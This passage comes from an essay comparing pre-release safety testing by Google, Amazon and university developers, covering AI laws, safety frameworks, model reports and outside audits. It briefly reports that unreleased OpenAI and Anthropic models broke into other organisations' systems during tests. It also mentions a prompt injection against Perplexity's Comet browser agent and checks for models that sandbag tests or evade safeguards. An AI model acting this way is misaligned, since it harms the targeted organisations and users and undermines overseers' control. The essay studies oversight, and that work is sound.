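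AI conferences have tried to fill some of this gap. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, asked authors for statements on the broader impact of their work, and several conferences have since used checklists or ethics reviewers. Shevlane points out that authors have an incentive to avoid controversial topics in these statements. This is unsurprising, since the statements accompany papers they want accepted.

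A more basic problem is that conference ethics review can come too late. Researchers often post a paper publicly while the conference is still reviewing it, and conferences generally tolerate this. By the time an ethics reviewer objects, the model may already be online, and rejecting the paper won't remove it. Conference checks also don't separate universities from companies very well. A Google researcher who submits a paper has to meet the same requirements as a professor, but the requirements don't apply to a Google product that never appears in a paper.

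### Laws aimed at large developers

Companies that build the largest AI models now face rules that apply to hardly any university. California was the first US state to pass such rules, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, both laws define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. They define a large frontier developer as one that built such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

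| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties fall on | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; assess catastrophic risk | Publish and follow a safety framework; assess catastrophic risk | Test the model, including with deliberate attacks; assess and reduce risks |
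| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois has gone further than either state. Its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year. The requirement starts in 2028.

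The two American state laws in the table mostly require companies to write down what they will do and then do it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that law's obligations as disclosure and transparency requirements. According to ZwillGen (2025), they include whistleblower protections and a duty to update the framework every year. A company that breaks its published framework can now be fined, so the framework is more than a voluntary promise. But because companies still write their own frameworks, one that promises very little testing could comply more easily than one that promises a lot.

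SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It wouldn't cover a biased hiring tool, for example. The EU requires more testing, although much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Most leading Western companies signed the code but Meta did not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the separate rules for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring and education, until at least 2 December 2027.

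The fines differ greatly in size. For a company with $10 billion in yearly sales, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of sales, while the EU's maximum of $300 million is 3%. In the liability example above, a $1 million fine would do almost nothing to make the $20 million testing programme worthwhile. The state laws will probably have more effect through publicity and the reports that officials receive than through fines.

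These laws do not show that companies are careful. Most of the duties are less than a year old or haven't started, and legislators may have passed them because they expected too little care otherwise. New York's legislature wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the "scale of the foreseeable risks" (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). That standard is close to the definition of caution used here, but the thresholds are based on computing power, which is only a rough guide to risk.

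### Which laws exempt universities

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, along with Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. California has no such exemption, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

The difference matters less than it seems. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ of them. At $2 an hour per chip, a single training run of that size would cost about $140 million. Many universities take in more than $500 million a year, so they fall outside California's law mainly because of the cost of computing. That cost also keeps out companies with smaller models. A specialised biology model could be quite dangerous and still fall far below the 10²⁶ threshold, whoever built it.

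The EU AI Act exempts certain research activities rather than certain institutions. Article 2 contains two research exclusions, neither of which mentions universities. One covers systems and models built and used solely for "scientific research and development". The other covers any research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except "testing in real world conditions".

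So a company laboratory that builds a model purely to study how models learn could qualify for the first exclusion, and a university group could lose it. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns academics that their work may fall under the Act. A common example is posting a model for anyone to download, because a public release may serve purposes besides science. The Act also has a partial exemption for open-source systems, which helps some academic groups but doesn't cover high-risk uses.

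Hospital researchers face a related difficulty if they want to run a diagnostic model in "silent mode", where it makes predictions but doesn't influence care. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* notes that the Act does not define "real-world conditions" in general terms, which leaves the status of such a study unclear.

### Whether company testing counts as research

The same gap led to a serious dispute after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. If those tests were pre-release research, the AI Act might not apply to them.

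Companies can argue straightforwardly from the text that the second exclusion applies. It covers "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service, and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. The exception for real-world testing doesn't obviously help regulators, because it seems to have been written for planned trials outside a laboratory, with participants and official approval, and nobody planned for these models to reach the outside world.

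Regulators could reply that a company can put a model into service without selling it, as Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use" in the EU. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal articles, adds that a general-purpose model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, when the Act was not yet in force. On this reading, the Act could apply during a similar period today if staff were using the unreleased model for their work in the EU.

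Pistillo also argues that research aimed at a product does not count as "scientific research" under the first exclusion. Similarly, EU chemicals law treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, but treats scaling up a production process as product research. By analogy, a small experiment in a sealed environment would be exempt from the AI Act, but using a frontier model to help build its successor might not be.

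There are good objections to this argument. The chemicals law is only an analogy, and the AI Act does not define either kind of research. The recital about internal systems also exempts purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Most importantly, the argument is about models that staff already use for their work. It is much weaker for a model that a company is still only testing, and Pistillo accepts that research and testing before internal deployment arguably fall outside the Act.

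The European Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He said the Act would need updating if the exemption is that broad.

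In October, the EU's AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after it judged the documents they had supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing their replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, and that people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That theory would avoid some of the difficulty, because developers of the most powerful models on the EU market already have to assess risks while they develop them.

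California's SB 53 is clearer on this point, explicitly requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. If the European Commission or a court accepts the broad reading of the AI Act's exemption, the Act will leave companies about as free as universities to test unreleased models, even though a company's model may be able to do far more damage if it gets out.

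## What Google and Amazon publish about their own testing

Whatever regulators decide about unreleased models, Google and Amazon already publish a good deal about how they test the models they release. Each has a safety framework that contains its promises, and each publishes cards and reports on particular models. The companies wrote these documents about themselves, so it helps to put the same questions to all of them:

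- Which harms did the developer test for?
- Which version of the model did it test, and were the safeguards on or off?
- Who ran the tests, and who only read the results?
- How long did the testing take, and did it end before release?
- What were the results, including the bad ones?
- What result would have counted as too dangerous?
- Did any result delay, limit or change the release?

### Amazon's thresholds

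Amazon published its framework around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. It sets one threshold for each of three dangers: weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it can give expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The instruction must also go materially beyond what is available from public research or an internet search.

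None of the thresholds contains a number. If a model raised novices' chance of completing a dangerous task from 1% to 5%, Amazon would have to decide whether that was "material", and it could decide after seeing the result. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) likewise criticizes other companies' frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

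Amazon is fairly specific about who decides whether to hold back a model. If a model crosses a threshold, the testing team must report it to a senior vice-president, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then review the evidence and make a "go/no-go decision". All of these people work for Amazon, and the senior vice-president is responsible for building the model.

The framework also separates two kinds of test. A "maximal capability evaluation" looks for the most dangerous things a model can do, and a "safeguards evaluation" checks whether filters and other protections stop people from getting the model to do them. Developers need both because people find ways around filters.

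### What the Nova Premier report shows

In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Amazon researchers Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) describe how the company applied the framework to what was then its most capable model. They conclude, in bold type, that the model is safe for public release, but their results are more mixed.

The most worrying result came from Nemesys Insights, an outside firm. It tested Nova Premier on 120 prompts about synthetic biology, microbiology and ways of delivering biological agents. Three experts graded each answer "blind", though the report doesn't specify what information was withheld from them. Nova Premier directly answered 78 of the prompts, including 44 that experts had marked as ones it should definitely not answer. Amazon gives the failure rate as 61%, which implies that experts had marked about 72 prompts this way. The direct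 answers scored an average of 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

Nemesys concluded, from what Amazon calls a limited exploratory analysis, that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold. METR, the other reviewer, judged only whether the model could automate AI research. Amazon writes in the report's introduction that external reviewers agree the model is safe for public release, but the findings it reports from them are narrower than that.

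The Nemesys test also couldn't show whether the model had crossed the threshold, which is about what a non-expert could do with the model's help. Amazon's framework describes the right test for this, an uplift study, in which one group of people attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without. The Premier report mentions uplift studies in its summary, but in the weapons test it describes, experts graded answers and no novices took part. The report describes no expert test of radiological or nuclear help.

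Some of the other tests ran with safeguards on. In one hacking exercise, a content filter stopped the model before it produced a working attack, and Krishna and colleagues treat this as a limit on the harm the model could do. That is fair when evaluating safeguards, but the exercise provides little evidence of the model's maximum capability. METR noticed that filters were also active during simulated research scenarios, and recommended repeating some of the tests without them. The report names no outside reviewer for cyberattacks. Amazon's own security teams tried to get the model to write malware and find unknown software flaws, and concluded that it met the requirements.

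Amazon also ran 100 rounds of a simulation in which several copies of the model worked together or competed. Other AI models graded the copies' behaviour for problems such as unsafe use of tools or getting around safeguards, and flagged 32.2% of the Nova Premier agents for review, compared with 17.4% for the earlier and weaker Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed the behaviour and found none of it crossed a threshold. The report gives no examples of what the flagged agents did, so readers can't judge for themselves.

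The report doesn't include how long the testing took. It appeared in July 2025, at least two months after Amazon released the model at the end of April. Amazon may well have finished the tests before release, but the report has no dates that would confirm this.

### A result that changed a release

Amazon's next evaluation was better in several ways. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study by Nemesys with nearly 800 participants. In the study, the model meaningfully improved people's performance on the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Nemesys still judged the model to be below the overall weapons threshold. Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring for the relevant topics in response.

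This is the best evidence of caution in Amazon's documents, because a test found a problem and the company added safeguards. The evidence would be stronger if Amazon had published the size of the effect, the date it added the safeguards, or a second test showing that they worked. The finding also makes the Premier evaluation look worse, because the Premier report described no such test and so readers couldn't tell whether that model gave similar help.

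The study may have been too small to rule out a moderate amount of help from the model in the other three domains. Suppose Amazon's contractor divided 800 people equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, and then into groups of 100 with and without the model. By the formula given earlier, 100 people per group is just enough to reliably detect a rise in success from 40% to 60%, but detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take almost 400. The report doesn't give the actual split. If it was similar, the model could easily have helped people moderately and still been rated "below the threshold".

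The benchmark results are also hard to interpret because the report doesn't specify what score Amazon would have considered unacceptable. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, on which expert virologists with internet access average 22.1%. Amazon may be right that this result was acceptable, since a model can outscore experts on a written test without being able to guide a novice through making a weapon.

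METR again agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It relied mainly on transcripts and scores from Amazon, which also supplied information to help METR rule out that the tests had badly underestimated the model's abilities. METR's judgement is useful outside evidence, but it depends on Amazon having shared accurate and reasonably complete results.

Even the threshold is slightly unclear. In Amazon's framework, a model crosses the cyber threshold if it gives enough help to a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. The Nova 2.0 Lite report at one point describes the threshold as enabling a "non-expert" instead, though it refers to moderately skilled people again later in the same section. A model would probably have to be more capable to turn a beginner into a successful attacker, so the "non-expert"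 wording would let more dangerous models pass.

It can be just as hard to tell which model a result describes. Amazon's Nova Act, a product for building agents that carry out tasks on websites, uses a customised version of Nova 2.0 Lite. Krishna and colleagues write that their tests are "also indicative" of that version. An expert quoted by Fortune has warned that customised models can behave very differently from the original. An agent that can act on websites could also cause harm that a chatbot couldn't.

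In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that Amazon was retiring several of these models, including Premier, to concentrate on a single frontier model. In December, Amazon unveiled Ergo, which has open weights, according to Moore (2026) in *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model*. The filters and monitoring that Amazon strengthened after the radiological finding would be much less effective for an open-weight model.

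### The missing Gemini 2.5 Pro card

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental", but did not publish a model card at the time. This seemed to break its earlier promises to governments. In July 2023, Google and other AI companies had told the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, according to Fortune (2025), Google made similar promises, including to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and how it had assessed their risks.

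On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including development evaluations and "assurance evaluations", and that a model card was on its way. Google still had not published the card when Fortune ran its story a week later.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. In it, Google wrote that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available, and that a report on dangerous-capability tests was "coming soon". An AI governance expert told Fortune that the card was meagre. The fuller technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), was available by late June, about three months after people started using the model.

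Google disclosed its testing late, but the card doesn't show whether it also tested late. Outsiders would have seen the same delay whether Google finished every test in February and then spent two months on writing and legal review, or ran half the tests in April.

The delay is still weak evidence that Google hadn't finished its main tests before release. Suppose, for example, that you initially thought there was a 90% chance it had finished them, and that companies publish late half the time when they have finished testing and 90% of the time when they haven't. Learning that the card was late should then lower your estimate to about 83%. Your estimate should fall much further if you think companies that finish their tests nearly always publish on time.

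Google's statement to Fortune is some evidence that it tested the model before release, because it was a specific factual claim that staff could have contradicted. But "pre-release testing" could mean anything from a few benchmarks to months of red-teaming. Google could have settled the question only by publishing dated results for the version it released on 25 March.

In the later documents, it is hard to tell even which version of a model is meant. According to a footnote in an updated edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, the model previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" had been renamed "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The old name now referred to a newer version from 6 May. Someone who looked up the results for "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" could easily have attributed them to the wrong model.

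A company can also use the "experimental" label to postpone a promise to publish. If the promise applies to full releases, the company can give millions of people access to a model before publishing anything by calling it a preview. Other companies have drawn similar distinctions. At around the same time, OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Amazon plans to publish safety reports on further Nova models as they become generally available. These distinctions can be reasonable, since a small trial poses less risk than a full launch. But the companies choose the labels themselves, and a label doesn't change the model people are using.

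### What Google publishes now

Google has since disclosed its results more promptly. It released Gemini 3 in November 2025 with a model card and safety results, which a comment on the blog thezvi called an improvement on the 2.5 release. In a separate report on the most severe risks, Google acknowledged that its estimates of harm from weapons were "highly uncertain" because there is so little data, and that it used them mainly to decide which scenarios to prioritise.

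Google DeepMind has also kept revising its framework, and lists versions from May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The current one, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is built around "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without additional safeguards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, considers the current version an improvement overall, partly because it adds another set of levels to track and a stricter security standard. But it finds the new section on governance thin, and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Amazon's framework also relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

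Google sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, which lets readers see when a model is getting close to one. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* came out in February 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary on a site that tracks companies' policies, the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Amazon has only one threshold per danger, so a model that falls just short of it can get the same verdict as one that falls far short.

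The fullest document so far is Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), at more than 90 pages. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and describes independent outside testing for at least the first three. Google separately assessed what the model could do and how well the safeguards worked, which Amazon did not consistently do for Nova Premier. Google also considered whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

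On automated AI research, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", but also that some parts of the research were becoming automated, with humans still involved. The second finding is more informative than a simple pass because readers can compare it with the results for the next model.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. It gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*) and opened it to everyone thirteen days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). It published an account of its safety work on the day of the public release (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google published a much shorter document 22 days after the model's public release.

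The staged release may have been a response to test results. If a model is good at finding software flaws, it makes sense to give defenders a head start. But a company might also start with a few partners to find bugs, manage demand or attract attention. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's next model, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* announced its wide release 13 days later, the same gap as before. We can't tell from either gap how long the testing took, since it could have started months earlier.

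Both companies' frameworks concentrate on rare and severe harms, so someone worried mainly about a more ordinary one, such as a biased hiring tool, would learn very little from either. For such harms, Google (2026) describes separate content policies on matters such as child safety and medical information, and Amazon has a broader responsible-AI programme with eight "dimensions".

### The same questions for a university model

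Apertus is one of the few general-purpose language models to come from universities. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The developers put much of their effort into the training data. They filtered out toxic material and personal information, and removed pages from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including pages collected before the opt-out. They also changed the training method to make the model less likely to repeat long passages word for word, and tested whether this worked. Their technical report also includes standard safety benchmarks for problems such as toxic and biased text. But the project doesn't seem to have anything like Amazon's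 or Google's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks.

| | Google: Gemini 4 Argon | Amazon: Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite | Swiss universities: Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harms covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Toxic and biased text, repetition of training data |
| Version tested | Capabilities and safeguards assessed separately | Some Premier tests had filters switched on | Anyone can test the released weights |
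| Testers | Google and outside testers | Amazon and Nemesys; METR reviewed results | Mainly the developers |
| When results appeared | Month of general release | After general release | Month of release |
| A notable result | Parts of AI research becoming automated | Premier answered 61% of biology prompts it should have refused | Much less word-for-word repetition |
| Threshold | Critical capability levels and earlier warnings, set by Google | One per danger, without numbers, set by Amazon | None known for severe harms |
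| Did a result change the release? | Partners got it first, for unclear reasons | Yes, stronger filters and monitoring for Nova 2.0 Lite | No known case |

The two companies document far more testing than the universities do for the harms that could kill the most people. This doesn't show that the companies are more cautious, because their models can probably do much more damage. A common estimate of the computing used in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For Apertus this gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, so an elaborate study of radiological weapons might have been a poor use of the universities' money.

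It is also possible that nobody on the project gave those harms much thought. If somebody later finds a serious problem, the universities can't withdraw the weights.

However, outsiders can check most of what the universities claim. The developers released the model's weights, intermediate versions, training code and testing software, so another group could repeat the published tests or run the missing ones, now or in ten years. Outsiders could test Nova Premier only through the access Amazon gave them, and they lose that access once Amazon retires the model. After that, the public evidence about whether it could help with biological weapons will consist largely of Amazon's own report.

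### How far to trust a developer's account

Amazon's statement that Nova Premier was safe is weak evidence, because the company would have wanted to write it whether or not it was true. Amazon had no obvious reason to invent a 61% failure rate or a finding that its newer model helped people plan radiological attacks, so readers can be fairly confident that those tests took place and that the results were at least that bad.

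Publishing bad results also gives some reason to think that a developer isn't hiding everything unwelcome, though the developer may still have withheld the worst ones. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which answers questions from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes using independent outside experts "where appropriate". A company that decides when outside testing is appropriate can avoid it where it expects bad results, and its published documents wouldn't reveal this.

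The frameworks are good evidence of what a company promised, which gives staff, journalists and now regulators something to hold it to. The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro was persuasive because Google had already said what it would publish. The Swiss universities made no comparable promise about severe harms, so critics could not hold them to one.

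## Outside audits and counts of published research

A close reading of three developers' documents reveals little about companies or universities in general. Several outside groups have assessed dozens of developers on the same questions, mainly by reading what those developers publish. Others have counted the safety papers that companies and universities produce. These audits and counts cover far more organizations, but only two of the audits include systems that universities built.

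### Reports on 186 model releases

Reuel and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They read the reports that developers published with 186 model releases and looked for evaluations on seven topics, including bias, privacy, energy use and the working conditions of people who label data. They scored each release from 0 to 3 on each topic.

For bias, for example, a developer that doesn't mention testing gets 0. Writing "we check for bias" earns 1, and writing that the model scored 85% on a named bias benchmark earns 2. To get 3, the developer also has to describe the test in enough detail for readers to understand or repeat it. For energy use, a developer can get 1 just by saying which chips it used and how long they ran, because readers could roughly estimate the energy from that.

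Universities averaged 0.77, companies and non-profits 0.56, and governments 0.36. All of these scores are low, since even a vague mention of every topic would earn an average of 1.

| Topic | Universities (8 releases) | Companies (155 releases) | Google (15 releases) | Amazon (1 release) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.38 | 0.76 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Sensitive content | 0.88 | 0.97 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
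| Unequal performance between groups | 1.62 | 0.70 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Environmental costs | 1.50 | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.00 |
| Privacy | 0.12 | 0.30 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Financial costs | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.56 | 1.30 | 0.57 |

The universities' average comes from only eight releases by five developers. One of the five was a partnership that included Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the researchers otherwise count as a government developer.

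Universities did better than companies on three topics and worse on four. Two of the three were environmental and financial costs, which are worth reporting but have little to do with whether a model is safe to use. Without those two topics, the averages are 0.63 for universities and 0.57 for companies. Universities earned about half of their remaining points for testing whether a model works equally well for different groups, including speakers of different languages. A multilingual project such as EuroLLM will tend to report its scores by language anyway, so it can do well on this topic without looking for harm.

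Reuel and colleagues also ran a statistical analysis that adjusted for factors such as the year, the developer's country and whether the model's weights were open. Environmental reporting was the only topic on which universities clearly differed from companies. The universities' odds of a higher score were about four times those of companies, but the 95% interval runs from just above 1 to about 15. When the researchers repeated the analysis with more cautious starting assumptions, they could no longer rule out equal odds.

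Companies differ from each other much more than they differ from universities. Google's 1.30 was the highest average of any developer, while xAI scored 0 on every topic for all three of its releases. Amazon's 0.57 is almost exactly the company average, but it comes from a single release, which mentioned four topics vaguely and the other three not at all. Google's reporting became less detailed over time, so its average overstates how well it reports on its recent models.

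None of the seven topics covers weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The researchers found reports by outside testers such as METR but left them out because those testers focus on dangers such as biological weapons. Amazon's study of whether its model could help people plan a radiological attack would therefore have earned it no points. The scores are useful for judging harms such as biased hiring tools, but not the risk of an epidemic.

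In a separate comparison, developers' own reports also averaged 0.77, while evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64. This second 0.77 must cover a different set of reports, because universities were the only sector to average that much at release. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because a developer gets a 0 for any topic it ignores, while outsiders are scored only on topics they studied.

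The researchers also interviewed ten people at for-profit and non-profit developers. One, from a for-profit developer, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This comment is better evidence for the usual complaint about companies than any of the scores, because it is about running tests rather than publishing the results. The same person said that bias gets reasonable attention but isn't a priority, and that companies downplay it in the current political climate.

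But interviewees also described a shortage of resources outside the large companies. One suggested that non-profits evaluate less widely because they have less money, and another, from a non-profit, mentioned a lack of research staff. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common either problem is. A company that skips a test it could easily afford seems more to blame than a small laboratory that can't afford one, but users of an untested model face the same risk either way.

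### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can plan and carry out a complex task, such as fixing a program or booking a trip, with little human involvement. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) documented 67 agents available in 2024, using public information and corrections from developers. Companies built 49 of them, and academic groups built 18.

The academic groups were more open about how their agents work, with 16 of the 18 sharing their code, compared with 17 of the 49 companies. But few developers of either kind published safety tests. The researchers found public information about internal safety evaluations for five of the 67 agents, and external ones for six. Most of the agents with formal, publicly reported safety testing came from a few large companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

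Which side looks more cautious depends on whether you count shared code or published safety tests. Other people can look for problems in shared code, but there's no guarantee that anyone will. A published test means somebody has already looked, though readers may have to trust the company's account of the results.

The numbers are too small to show that companies are more likely to publish tests. Even if all five agents with internal evaluations came from companies, this could be chance. Companies built most of the 67 agents, so five picked at random would all come from companies about 20% of the time. Casper and colleagues also describe the academic systems as typically simpler, so some of them may have needed less testing.

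The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), can't be used for the comparison because its stricter criteria excluded the academic groups. It covered 30 prominent agents. To qualify, an agent needed substantial public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer in one of several groups of leading AI companies.

Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. Nine developers reported scores on capability benchmarks. According to the AI Agent Index's website, 13 of the agents could work with very little supervision. Developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those 13: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

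Staufer and colleagues distinguished missing information from missing tests, writing "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they had confirmed that something did not exist. They also recorded only tests of the agent, not of the model inside it. Nearly all the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish their own safety tests. A small firm that builds an agent on Claude might reasonably rely on Anthropic's testing for some risks.

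It can't rely on that testing to cover the risks of letting a model act on websites. In 2025, security researchers found that malicious web pages could slip commands to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no third-party testing of it.

The share of developers who replied to the researchers also fell, from 36% in the first edition to 23% in the second. Staufer and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of the academic groups, which had been more likely to answer. This is modest evidence that academic developers are more open, but answering an email about a system takes much less effort than testing it.

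### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than test results. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The experts could choose how to weight the indicators within each area. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get each company's overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

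| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The institute didn't grade Amazon or any university. The panel thought even the best companies fall well short, but universities could be better, worse or about the same.

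Risk assessment is the area closest to pre-release testing. Reviewers gave the top three companies credit for documenting their evaluations, testing versions of their models without the usual safety training, and working with outside testers. But almost no company had an independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used a model widely before outside testing was complete.

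The reviewers also complained that none of the nine companies had run an uplift study on the flagship models the institute examined. Amazon, which the institute did not grade, published one for Nova 2.0 Lite, so on this one point it appears to have done more than any of the nine.

The other five areas are less closely related to testing and include military contracts, the protection of whistleblowers, and whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could test its models very thoroughly and still lose marks for disagreeing with that statement, so the overall grades partly depend on a judgment about policy.

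### Weaker promises to pause

The most worrying finding, from the Future of Life Institute, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic had promised a unilateral pause and now promises only to consider one, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and one reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its commitment.

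The race model described earlier predicts this, because a company with a close rival loses more by stopping. It is also stronger evidence than a low grade from a strict panel, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework. But it is evidence about what companies promise, and they may not have released any model that their old frameworks would have held back. A company could also test as much as before while reserving the right to carry on.

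Weakening a commitment doesn't make companies less cautious than universities, which have rarely made such promises. A developer that weakens a commitment may still be bound by more than a developer that never made one.

### How much to trust the grades

As Axios points out, the Future of Life Institute has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates who share that concern. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the seven reviewers, says in a quote on the institute's website that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the companies' frameworks, which mostly make pausing conditional.

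A panel with these views will probably give lower grades than a panel of industry engineers would. This matters less for the ranking, because a strict panel would lower every company's grade. Six of the seven reviewers also hold university posts, so academics were judging companies by a standard that nobody has applied to academic developers.

The survey may have affected the ranking too. The five companies that completed it took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, or answering may have earned companies credit for practices that others keep private. Taking part was also one of the 37 indicators. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies claim and often can't tell poor practice from poor transparency.

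Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-source efforts. It publishes its models' weights so that its business customers can decide how to adapt the models and which safety controls to add. The objection is reasonable for some of the indicators. One indicator measures whether a company prevents people from removing its safeguards through further training, which nobody who publishes weights can do reliably. However, publishing weights doesn't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or answering the survey.

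The objection matters for universities because they usually publish their weights as well. If the institute graded the Swiss universities behind Apertus on the same 37 indicators, they would probably do badly, partly because they are open and partly because they lack the policies the institute expects of a large company. It would be hard to tell from the grade how carefully they built the model.

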